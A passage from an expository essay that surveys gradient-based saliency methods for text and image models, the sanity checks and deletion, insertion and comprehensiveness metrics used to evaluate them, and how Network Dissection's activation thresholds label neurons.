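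Captum is a library for PyTorch models. Its developers wanted to make methods that mostly came from computer vision available in other fields, as they explain in *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch*. According to Captum's source code, the `Saliency` class cites Simonyan and colleagues and by default returns the absolute value of every derivative. For text, that gives hundreds of numbers per token, and the user has to choose how to combine them.

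Code for combining such numbers is easy to find. Captum's tutorial *IMDB TorchText Interpret* sums the scores across the embedding and then rescales them, and a tutorial for TextAttack, another language library, contains almost the same two lines. Both tutorials apply them to integrated gradients, where summing makes sense because the method has already multiplied the gradients by the change in the embedding. But a user who pastes the lines after `Saliency`, which returns absolute values by default, gets the L1 norm, up to scale. With absolute values turned off, the result is a multiple of the mean. The code runs without an error in each case.

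Interpreto, a newer library, also has a method called `Saliency` and cites Simonyan and colleagues for it. But by default it multiplies the gradients by the embeddings, according to Interpreto's *Saliency* documentation page. Two researchers using the default settings of their respective libraries could therefore report "saliency" scores with the same citation, even though one measured sensitivity and the other estimated a contribution.

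### Two reasons for a default

Google's Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) lets users inspect a model's predictions in a web browser. *The Language Interpretability Tool* introduced LIT in August 2020, and Google has since renamed it the Learning Interpretability Tool. Google's tutorial on using LIT to debug prompts for Gemma, a family of open-weight language models, uses the gradient's L2 norm and describes it as the magnitude of each earlier token's influence on the output.

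Besides simplicity and speed, Google justifies this choice by saying that the method "has been shown to perform well in classification and other settings" and is "well-understood and utilized widely across the interpretability research community". Good performance in a relevant test would be evidence of validity. Wide use makes results easier to compare, but it is evidence of validity only if earlier users tested the method themselves. Wallace and colleagues, for example, reported no such test.

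Researchers still switch between norms without testing the difference. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, studied why language models respond differently to prompts with the same meaning. They note that a 2022 paper by Yin and Neubig used the L1 norm to calculate saliency scores, and that they use the L2 norm instead. They do not compare the two, but their mathematics provides a justification. If *g* is the gradient of the next token's log probability and Δ*h* is the difference between the model's internal vectors for two similar prompts, the change in log probability is at most about

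‖*g*‖ · ‖Δ*h*‖,

where both lengths are L2 norms. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the size of a dot product. The L1 norm would also give a valid limit if Liu and Chu measured Δ*h* by its largest single entry. Their choice is therefore reasonable for bounding how far an output can move. But they also call the norm the "overall contribution" of the vector to the log probability, and the inequality doesn't support that. In the example above, the norm is 5 and the estimated contribution is 0.

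### Planted shortcuts

The claim of good performance has better support, although most of it came after the tools were released. Bastings and colleagues first posted their test in November 2021, two years after AllenNLP Interpret and more than a year after LIT. Jasmijn Bastings had also helped build LIT.

The test looks for shortcuts, which are simple rules that a model learns from its training data but that are not expected to hold elsewhere. Bastings and colleagues invented tokens that did not occur in the data and used them to plant three kinds of shortcut:

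- Single token: the token "#0" means that the label is 0, and "#1" means that it is 1.
- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

To create an example with an ordered pair, they took a random text from the original data, inserted the two tokens at random positions in a randomly chosen order, and set the label to match that order, regardless of the text's original sentiment. These examples made the training set 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put one of the special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the model could not treat every text with a strange token as a special case.

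To check that the models used the shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues built a test set in which every text contained one. Models trained on the mixed data classified at least 99.7% of these texts correctly, while models trained only on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. Nothing else in the texts could have predicted the labels, so the planted tokens had to be the most important ones. Learning the shortcut did little harm to accuracy on ordinary texts, which fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

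Bastings and colleagues then ranked the tokens with each saliency method and scored the rankings by precision and mean rank. Precision is the share of the planted tokens that appear in first place for a one-token shortcut, or in the first two places for a two-token shortcut. Mean rank is how far down the list a reader has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If the planted tokens in a text come 1st and 40th, the precision for that text is 0.5 and the rank is 40.

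### Success on BERT, failure on an LSTM

The tests covered two architectures, BERT and an LSTM, which is a kind of recurrent network. There were three datasets: single sentences from film reviews (SST2), full film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. These are the precision scores:

| Dataset and shortcut | BERT, L2 norm | BERT, gradient times input | LSTM, L2 norm | LSTM, gradient times input |
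|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single token | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| SST2, token in context | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| SST2, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| IMDB, single token | 0.99 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
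| Toxicity, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

On BERT, the L2 norm finds nearly all the planted tokens and beats methods that need more compute on every two-token shortcut. LIME, even with 3,000 altered copies of each text, scores only 0.59 to 0.88 on those shortcuts in its best overall configuration. Finding the planted tokens didn't require a signed score, although some researchers had dismissed the L2 norm because it has no sign.

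On the LSTM, the L2 norm does much worse on two-token shortcuts. A score of about 0.5 suggests that it usually finds one token and misses the other. The missing token can be far down the list. For ordered pairs in full film reviews, the mean rank is 50 on the LSTM and 2 on BERT. Gradient times input beats the L2 norm in seven of the nine LSTM tests, ties in one and loses in one. Neither method is better in general. A developer who tested only the single-token shortcut in film reviews would have thought both worked well on the LSTM.

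Precision can also make a method look worse than it is. The L2 norm has a precision of only 0.37 on the single-token shortcut in toxic comments, but it gives the shortcut token a mean rank of 2. A developer who looked at the first few highlighted words would usually have found the shortcut.

The L1 and L2 norms gave the same results on BERT to two decimal places and differed very little on the LSTM, so a switch between them like Liu and Chu's was harmless in these tests. Taking the mean of the same gradients instead made a large difference, with scores between 0.34 and 0.46 on BERT. Bastings and colleagues used this to explain why a 2021 paper that used the mean had found only 12% to 13% of the single-token shortcuts it looked for in SST2. A reader of that paper could have concluded that gradients were of little use for the task, when the likely problem was the use of the mean.

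This partly justifies the choice of the L2 norm in earlier tools. Bastings and colleagues recommended it for BERT users who want to know whether a simple combination of tokens determines the label. They ran each test once on one trained model and used only English texts with two possible labels. They did not establish why the architectures differ, but suggested that BERT's residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy. The test also covers only the highest-ranked tokens. Those are the tokens that matter to someone looking for a shortcut, but the test does not show whether the rest of the heatmap is meaningful.

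*Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial from the developers of the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT), warns against relying on gradient times input for classifiers that are not LSTMs. It also shows why a high L2 norm needs a follow-up test. In a negative film review, the norm gave substantial weight to "actress" and "her", which could suggest that the classifier was reacting to gender. But changing the words to "actor" and "his" left the prediction and its confidence almost unchanged. The norm measures the response to the most effective small change in an embedding, and replacing "actress" with "actor" is a different change.

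### From classifiers to models that write

The Gemma tutorial uses a LIT module called Sequence Salience, which helps developers debug prompts for models that generate text. Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024) presented the module in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*. They included the L2 norm and gradient times input because each needs only one call to the model, which matters when the model is large and a user is waiting. They described earlier results on these methods as mixed, said that success depends on the architecture and the task, and noted that most such methods "do not causally predict model behavior". They also cited Bastings and colleagues as recommending the L2 norm as a good default, though that recommendation was only for BERT and the new tool came ready to use with Gemma, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-2.

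A later test suggests that the result does not carry over well. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, used about 29,000 natural sentences that require a model to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They calculated how much each token mattered to the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms. They then identified the verb's subject with a grammar parser and counted a method as successful if at least one of its top two tokens belonged to that subject.

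They compared gradient scores with methods that divide the output score among the tokens by working through the model's layers. For the gradient norm, they tried the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm and reported whichever did better.

| Model | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Best layer-by-layer method | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.775 | 0.292 | 0.775 | 0.080 |
| BERT large | 0.555 | 0.212 | 0.641 | 0.080 |
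| GPT-2 small | 0.592 | 0.262 | 0.867 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.579 | 0.321 | 0.885 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.283 | 0.365 | 0.884 | 0.241 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.275 | 0.377 | 0.885 | 0.241 |

The gradient norm ties for first place on the smaller BERT, which agrees with the earlier result. On GPT-2 it is well above chance but far behind the best method, and on Llama it is barely better than random scores. Gradient times input does only slightly better on Llama and no better than chance on the smaller GPT-2, so it is not a good substitute. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the model families differ so much.

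Right answers based on grammar are less certain than planted ones. Grammar determines which word *should* control the verb, but a model could choose the correct form using another clue, such as "these" before a plural noun. A method that pointed to "these" would then be faithful but marked wrong. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap on Llama, because another method put part of the subject in its top two 88% of the time. That method is a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, which Wojciech Samek, one of the paper's authors, had helped invent. However, a rival method came first on GPT-2. The test did not include Gemma, so the L2 norm could work better there than on Llama, but good results on BERT are only weak evidence that it would.

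The main example in Google's tutorial shows how such a tool can still be useful. A developer prompts Gemma to recommend dishes and includes several worked examples. In one of them, a diner dislikes onions, but the recommendation for onion soup is "You have to try it". Gemma then recommends a quiche as "worth trying" to someone who can't eat eggs. In Tenney and colleagues' version of this case, the heatmap highlights the analysis of the onion soup, and the developer notices that the recommendation on the next line is wrong. After the developer corrects that line, Gemma's advice on the quiche becomes "Avoid".

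The evidence that the faulty line mattered comes from correcting it and rerunning the model. The heatmap drew the developer's attention to the right part of the prompt, but a careful reader might have found the mistake without it. Tenney and colleagues did not compare the L2 norm with random highlights, a comparison that would have shown how much the scores themselves helped.

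## What did sanity checks find about saliency maps and their scores?

A heatmap can highlight the right part of an input without depending on the model at all. An edge detector, for example, marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. It still outlines the bird in a photograph, and a viewer told that the outline explained a model's prediction would probably believe it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer et al., 2018) compared the output of an edge detector with saliency maps for the same photographs and found some of them strikingly similar. The paper proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned.

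### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test starts with a trained network and its saliency map for an image. The experimenter replaces the weights in the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and recomputes the map, then repeats this one layer further down each time until nothing the network learned is left. For Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, this took 17 steps. In a variant, Adebayo and colleagues randomized only one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a lot in either case.

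The second test trains a new network on the same images after shuffling their labels. Large networks can memorize even random labels, so Adebayo and colleagues trained each one until it got more than 95% of the training images right. On new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. For example, if a network trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses produces the same maps as one trained on the true diagnoses, the maps can't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

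Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using the rank correlation between their pixel scores, once with signs and once with absolute values. For ImageNet, they also measured visual similarity with SSIM, which compares images patch by patch, and with a measure that compares the directions of edges in the two maps. Besides Inception v3, they tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing.

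Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which produces a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient that gives cleaner pictures, failed. So did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together. The maps from both failed methods hardly changed, however many layers had random weights. In one example, where a network estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the skeleton, the guided backpropagation map looked virtually the same whether the network was trained or had entirely random weights, so a doctor could not have used it to tell whether the network had learned anything.

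Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. The shape of the bird was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights, and the correlation between absolute values stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as randomization began. The shape remains visible because both methods multiply a gradient term by the input. If a white digit is on a black background, the background pixels have the value 0, so their scores are 0 whatever the gradient is, and even a random gradient produces a picture of the digit. Maps of absolute values will therefore look nearly the same for a trained and an untrained network, but displaying the signs in different colours gives viewers a chance of noticing the difference.

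### Why guided backpropagation draws edges

Most of these networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Ordinary backpropagation passes derivatives back only through the ReLU units that were active on the input. Guided backpropagation also sets every negative derivative to 0. Adebayo and colleagues report that Nie, Zhang and Patel had analyzed this rule mathematically earlier in 2018 and found that it partly reconstructs the input image under certain conditions, including random weights drawn from a normal distribution. The resulting map looks sensible because it resembles the photograph.

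Adebayo and colleagues worked through a simpler case to show where edges in a saliency map can come from. Their network slides one 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, applies ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Nine filter positions include a given pixel, and each multiplies it by a different filter weight. The gradient at that pixel is the sum of the weights from the positions where the ReLU unit is active. In a uniform part of the image, all nine units are in the same state, so the gradient is the same throughout that part. Near an edge, some units are active and others are not, so the gradient changes, even if the filter's weights are random.

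But the calculation applies to ordinary gradients, which passed the test on the large network. Adebayo and colleagues only suggested that something similar might happen when many convolutional layers are stacked. The calculation explains how a map can show edges without any training, but not why one method still does so in a deep network and another doesn't.

### When the right map stays the same

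The check assumes that the correct map for a random network differs from the correct map for a trained one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that this may be false. A trained network responds to the digit in an MNIST image, and a random network may too, because the image contains nothing else. If both maps highlight the digit, both could be right. Many ImageNet photographs also have a single object in the middle.

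Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the two correct maps had to differ:

- They erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognize which images were incomplete.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits. One network had to identify the shape and another the digit, and each reached 99% accuracy.
- They put two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only the photograph from a fixed group of five classes determined the label. The network reached about 77% accuracy.

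Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed. In the last task, for example, maps from the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while maps from a random network highlighted both halves of the picture.

This refutes the broad claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye, which had misled earlier researchers, but here the right answer was known and the difference was large. The result doesn't help the doctor with the X-ray, whose map still looks the same whether or not the network has been trained. Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that if both methods pass on suitable tasks, the check gives no reason to prefer either. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) had a similar outcome that year, when every method it compared passed full randomization on a simple network.

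### Noise gets the best score

Some researchers went beyond pass and fail and treated a larger change in the map as a sign of a better method. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed what is wrong with this. One factor in SSIM is

(2*σ*ₐᵦ + *C*) / (*σ*ₐ² + *σ*ᵦ² + *C*),

where *σ*ₐ² and *σ*ᵦ² are the variances of the scores in a patch of each map, *σ*ₐᵦ is their covariance and *C* is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about 0, so the factor is close to 0 and the maps count as completely different. Adebayo and colleagues had measured this themselves when they calibrated SSIM, and got less than 0.001 for two random maps. A method that ignored the network and drew new random dots each time would therefore get almost the best possible result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise,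 which could account for part of their good performance.

Binder and colleagues also objected to randomizing from the top down. While the lower layers keep their trained weights, they determine what the upper layers can respond to. If the lower layers don't react to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after the upper layers are randomized. Strong activations also tend to stay important when the weights above them are randomized. Suppose one group of neurons is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and both feed into a neuron through random weights. By their theorem, there is at most about a 3% chance that the stronger group contributes positively and the weaker group contributes more.

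Networks with skip connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged, are an even clearer case. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the top of such a network, ResNet-34, its scores for 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The saliency map barely changed, which was correct because the network had barely changed.

They also compared the randomization check with a test in which they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph with blurred copies, one after another, and recorded how much the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, even though they do worse under randomization. This is weaker evidence than the theorems, because blurring a patch destroys its edges,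 so a map that marks edges may choose damaging patches without containing much information about the network. They acknowledged that the blurring test has problems of its own. Five of the six authors had also helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation.

Binder and colleagues accepted the original premise that a map should change if the model does. They recommended using the check only to test whether randomization has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggested comparing the maps only where the model responds to the input, or leaving out the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. Both repairs are hard to define for networks in general. Two of them, Weber and Lapuschkin, later worked with Anna Hedström and Marina Höhne on another attempt to repair the test, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2024).

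Researchers often take a pass to mean more than this. *SUNY* (2023) reports that its new method passes and illustrates the result with one photograph. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomization and takes it as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", although random dots would also have low similarity. A review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), repeats the original conclusion that guided backpropagation doesn't depend on the model's parameters.

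### Grading a map by deleting pixels

A randomization check can expose a bad method, but it can't identify the best of several that pass. To compare those, researchers usually change the input and observe how the output changes. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) describes two widely used scores that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018.

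To compute the deletion score, the experimenter runs the network on the whole image, masks the most salient region, runs the network again, and continues with the next most salient region until the image is blank. The deletion score is the area under the curve that plots the network's score for the original class against the share of the image masked. A smaller area is better, because masking the important regions first should make the curve drop early. For the insertion score, the experimenter starts with a blurred image and restores the most salient regions first, so a larger area is better.

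Suppose an image has four regions, and the class score starts at 1. If one map's order gives 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the area is 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.30. (The first and last values count half.) If another map's order gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the area is 0.60, so the first map is rated better because its area is smaller.

For text, the usual scores are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which the ERASER benchmark made standard in 2020. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency measures how far it falls when only those words are kept. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both.

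Gomez and colleagues identified two weaknesses in the curves. First, the curves depend only on the order of the saliency scores. A map that gives three regions 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 gets the same result as one that gives them 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 with ties broken in the same order, though the first seems to attribute the decision almost entirely to one region. Second, the network wasn't trained on half-masked images. Gomez and colleagues ran the procedure on 100 photographs of birds and plotted the network's internal representations of them. With 40% of the image masked, the representations were already far from those of ordinary photographs. Blurring had a similar but apparently smaller effect. A drop in the class score may therefore mean that the region was important, or that the network performs poorly on images partly covered in black squares.

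Gomez and colleagues proposed using the saliency values themselves, by correlating each region's saliency with the change in class score when that region is removed or restored. Across 11 combinations of models and explanation methods, the correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.57 for deletion, but only from −0.12 to 0.04 for insertion. They concluded that nobody had designed the maps to have this property. But the two versions are supposed to measure the same property, so the gap between them is also a reason to doubt the measure. Gomez and colleagues said that user experiments would have to show whether the property is useful.

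### An edge detector wins

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) applied the logic of the randomization check to the scores. The researchers couldn't test validity directly because they didn't know the correct maps. But a valid metric has to be reliable, and they could test reliability with statistics from psychological testing. They treated each image as an examiner who ranks the saliency methods, so a reliable metric should rank the methods similarly from one image to the next.

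The study used one network, which classified 86% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set correctly, and applied four saliency methods and an edge detector to all 10,000 test images. For the first two scores, it deleted up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each image, starting with the most relevant pixels for one score and the least relevant for the other. It replaced the deleted pixels with the average colour of the dataset or with random colours. The third score, called faithfulness, was the correlation between the saliency values and the effects of changing single pixels.

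The rankings of saliency methods agreed little from image to image. Krippendorff's α, the usual measure of agreement, is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings agree no more than by chance. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value here was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which ranked in about the same place for most images. The method with the best average score may therefore not be the best for the next image. Low agreement alone doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, since one method could really be better for frogs and another for ships.

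The scores also ranked the methods differently depending on how pixels were deleted, which is harder to excuse. When the most relevant pixels were deleted first, gradient times input came top if they were replaced with the average colour, and SHAP, another attribution method, came top if they were replaced with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were deleted first, the order reversed, with the edge detector and a method called deep Taylor decomposition doing best and gradient times input coming last. An edge detector contains no information about the network, so a score that puts it near the top is not measuring faithfulness alone.

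Tomsett and colleagues suggested that the edge detector scored well because it gives low relevance to large areas of a single colour. Painting over parts of a blue sky with the average colour removes little that the network needs, so the class score stays high. The signed methods had a different problem. Their lowest scores are negative, so the procedure first deleted the pixels that supposedly counted against the prediction. These methods did beat random deletion on the 1,600 images where the network was least confident. Tomsett and colleagues presented their results as an example of what can go wrong, not as a finding about every model.

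### The fill-in value chooses the winner

Switching from average to random colours changed the winner in that experiment. Some choice of fill-in is unavoidable, because an image network needs a number at every pixel, so "deleting" a pixel means replacing its value with another. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested 11 fill-ins with more than 15 saliency methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Some fill-ins used a single value, such as zero or the mean. Others added noise, shuffled nearby pixels or kept only some of the image's spatial frequencies. The ranking of methods by deletion score depended heavily on the fill-in, both for ResNet50, a convolutional network, and for a vision transformer.

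A linear model shows why this isn't just a quirk of deep networks. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of two pixels.

| | Weight 10, value 0 | Weight 1, value 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output after setting the pixel to 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Average change after adding noise between 0 and 1 | 5 | 0.5 |

When deleted pixels are filled with zeros, the second pixel matters more and gradient times input gives the best ranking, whereas with noise the first pixel matters more and the gradient ranks best. Picard and colleagues proved a general version of this result for linear models. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and two methods that mask parts of the image get the best possible deletion score when the fill-in is zero. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, get it when the fill-in is uniform noise. The choice of fill-in therefore determines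 whether the test rewards estimates of contribution or of sensitivity, even when a paper reports a deletion score without justifying that choice.

Rankings by insertion score were more stable, but only because a map scores well mostly by quickly making the altered images resemble the training images. Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image was from the training images in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the normal range, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly ordinary ones. The insertion score was therefore reliable but had low validity, like the hospital cost data in the first section.

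A good fill-in should remove information and keep the image looking normal to the network. None of the existing fill-ins did both. With most of them, the network still confidently predicted some class even after the fill-in had replaced the whole image. A generative model that paints in realistic content can also put back what was deleted. Suppose a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. The saliency map correctly marks the snow, the experimenter deletes it, and the generative model paints in new snow. The prediction doesn't change, so the correct map gets a bad score.

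Picard and colleagues proposed computing a fill-in image for each network that brings the activations in its second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. This image balanced the two goals better than the other fill-ins did. Part of that success follows from the design, since they used the network's output to measure how much information was removed, and that output depends on the same activations. They judged the new fill-in by these two goals, so it remains open whether the method that scores best with it is also the most faithful.

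### Better scores for the same explanations

Language models have the same problem with unfamiliar inputs, and Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far someone could exploit it. To compute comprehensiveness, the benchmark feeds the model a text with holes in it. A second model can easily learn to recognize such texts. Hsia and colleagues trained a BERT classifier to tell whether a text was complete, consisted only of highlighted words or had lost its highlighted words. They then put it in front of the original model:

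- If the text is complete, the original model answers as usual.
- If it consists only of the highlighted words for a prediction, the wrapper reports 100% confidence in that prediction.
- If the highlighted words are missing, the wrapper reports 0% confidence.

In their example, the original model is 70% confident that a review is positive and 40% confident without the highlighted words, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper turns the 40% into 0%, which raises the score to 0.7. The model's behaviour on real reviews stays the same, and so do the highlights. These are the results for film reviews, where the explanation was always the top 10% of words:

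| Source of the highlights | Comprehensiveness, original model | Comprehensiveness with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random words scored higher with the wrapper than any real explanation method did without it. The model's F1 score on the task was 92.4 throughout.

The experiment shows that a model's behaviour on complete texts places almost no limit on its comprehensiveness score. It doesn't establish that scores for ordinary models are wrong, and nobody is likely to deploy such a wrapper. But two ordinary models could make the same predictions for the same reasons and still get different scores because they respond differently to incomplete sentences. Hsia and colleagues also tested EVAL-X, which gives the highlighted words to a separate model trained on masked texts.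 EVAL-X is meant to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, for example by highlighting a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. They found two ways of encoding the answer that got the best possible EVAL-X scores. They saw this as a reason to rethink what such metrics should capture, not as proof that a good one is impossible.

### Comparing with random highlights

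The results for random words in that table suggest comparing explanations with random selections. If deleting any fifth of a review confuses a model, the drop after deleting the highlighted fifth is informative only when compared with the drop after deleting a random fifth. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) includes this comparison. It keeps the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest, removes or replaces the rest, and calculates how much of the prediction remains. Then it does the same with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so an uninformative explanation should score about 50%.

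The other tokens are removed in two ways. Deletion closes the gaps, which leaves a short, unnatural text. Replacement fills the gaps with tokens from other examples, excluding any that would give away the label.

In one worked example, a model is 78% confident that "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is a positive review, and 50% confident when the text is empty. Attention selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". If all the other words are deleted, the model's confidence is 72%, so the two selected words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the effect, and the win rate is 92%. If the other words are replaced instead, confidence is 61%, the selected words preserve 39% of the effect, and the win rate is 68%.

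Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient scores on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 examples from each of four English datasets. Here are some of the win rates for attention:

| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, inference between sentences | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, full film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full film reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |
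| DeepSeek 7B, single review sentences | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, inference between sentences | 77.3% | 77.5% |

In the first row, the same explanations look very good or slightly worse than random, depending on whether the other words are deleted or replaced. Deletion tended to give higher win rates for short texts and replacement for long ones, perhaps because deleting four fifths of a long review leaves text that barely resembles a review. Basu and Chakraborty counted a win rate above 55% as positive evidence, and the choice of procedure changed the conclusion in 5 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. They recommend reporting both win rates and treating the gap between them as a measure of uncertainty. By that measure, the result for Qwen is the least uncertain in the table.

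With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method had win rates below 50%. Basu and Chakraborty call these explanations "anti-faithful", which is too strong for many of them, because nine had win rates between 45% and 50%, close to what random highlights would get. Others were clearly bad, such as gradient scores for GPT-2 on sentence inference, which won only 29.5% of the time. In some short reviews, Llama 3.1's gradients highlighted the word "a" and none of the adjectives, and those highlights lost to every random set.

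Attention's win rate also depended on the wording of the prompt, ranging from 43.4% to 72.7% across five prompts for classifying review sentences with GPT-2. Anyone claiming that attention is faithful "for GPT-2" would therefore need to specify the prompt, the dataset and the way of deleting words.

Basu and Chakraborty also compared win rates with ERASER-style scores on written chains of reasoning from ten larger models, counting a raw comprehensiveness score above 0.5 as favourable. The two measures disagreed in 53 cases, and in 49 of them only the raw score was favourable. For instance, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model got a comprehensiveness score of 0.95 on commonsense questions but a win rate of 19%. Removing the supposedly important material damaged the answer, but removing random material usually damaged it more.

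Comparing a saliency method with random scores is fair only if both remove the same amount of text. Newer "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency keep or remove each word at random, with a probability that depends on its importance score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports that soft sufficiency rewards methods whose scores are high on average, because those methods keep more words. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, beating four gradient-based methods that kept about 18 to 21 words and got between 0.086 and 0.089.

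Huang and Chan corrected this by raising each method's importance scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. Random scores then came last on average for sufficiency, as they should, with both language models tested. But with Llama, random scores still beat three of the eight other methods on comprehensiveness, including attention. Those three methods may be no better than chance at finding the words Llama relies on, or the corrected comprehensiveness score may still fail to recognize a better ranking. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities because nobody knows which words Llama relied on, whereas Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens they had planted.

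## How did activation thresholds come to define what a neuron represents?

Saliency scores describe an input. To describe the network itself, researchers often pick one neuron, find the inputs that activate it most, and name what those inputs have in common. Automating this requires one threshold for how strongly a neuron must respond to count as active and another for how well a name must fit. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) chose a number for each.

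### Half a percent and 0.04

Bau and colleagues started from Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. A convolutional network applies the same neuron at many positions in an image, which produces a map of activations. For each neuron, they set a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection, and they counted the neuron as active wherever it exceeded that threshold. They then enlarged the map to the size of the image and compared the active pixels with the pixels that showed each concept.

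The score for this comparison is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that are active *and* show the concept divided by the number that are active *or* show it. A perfect match scores 1. Bau and colleagues called a neuron a detector for its best-matching concept if that concept scored above 0.04.

Suppose that, of 10,000 positions, the neuron is active at 50, water appears at 200, and both occur at 10. The union contains 50 + 200 − 10 = 240 positions, so the IoU is 10/240 ≈ 0.042 and the neuron counts as a water detector. If the cut-off is 1% instead of 0.5%, the neuron is active at 100 positions. If only one of the 50 new positions shows water, the IoU falls to 11/289 ≈ 0.038 and the neuron no longer counts as a detector, although neither the network nor the images have changed.

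Calling the neuron a "detector" also overstates the first result. The neuron is active at only 10 of the 200 positions with water, and at 40 positions without it. The association is real, since chance alone would produce an overlap of about one position, but most readers would expect a water detector to do better.

The two cut-offs also interact. If a neuron is active at 0.5% of positions and a concept covers a larger share *c* of them, their IoU can be at most 0.005/*c*. If *c* is more than 12.5%, this limit is below 0.04, so the neuron could not count as a detector for the concept even if it responded only to that concept. The exact limit varies in practice because Bau and colleagues computed each score only on images with labels of the relevant type.

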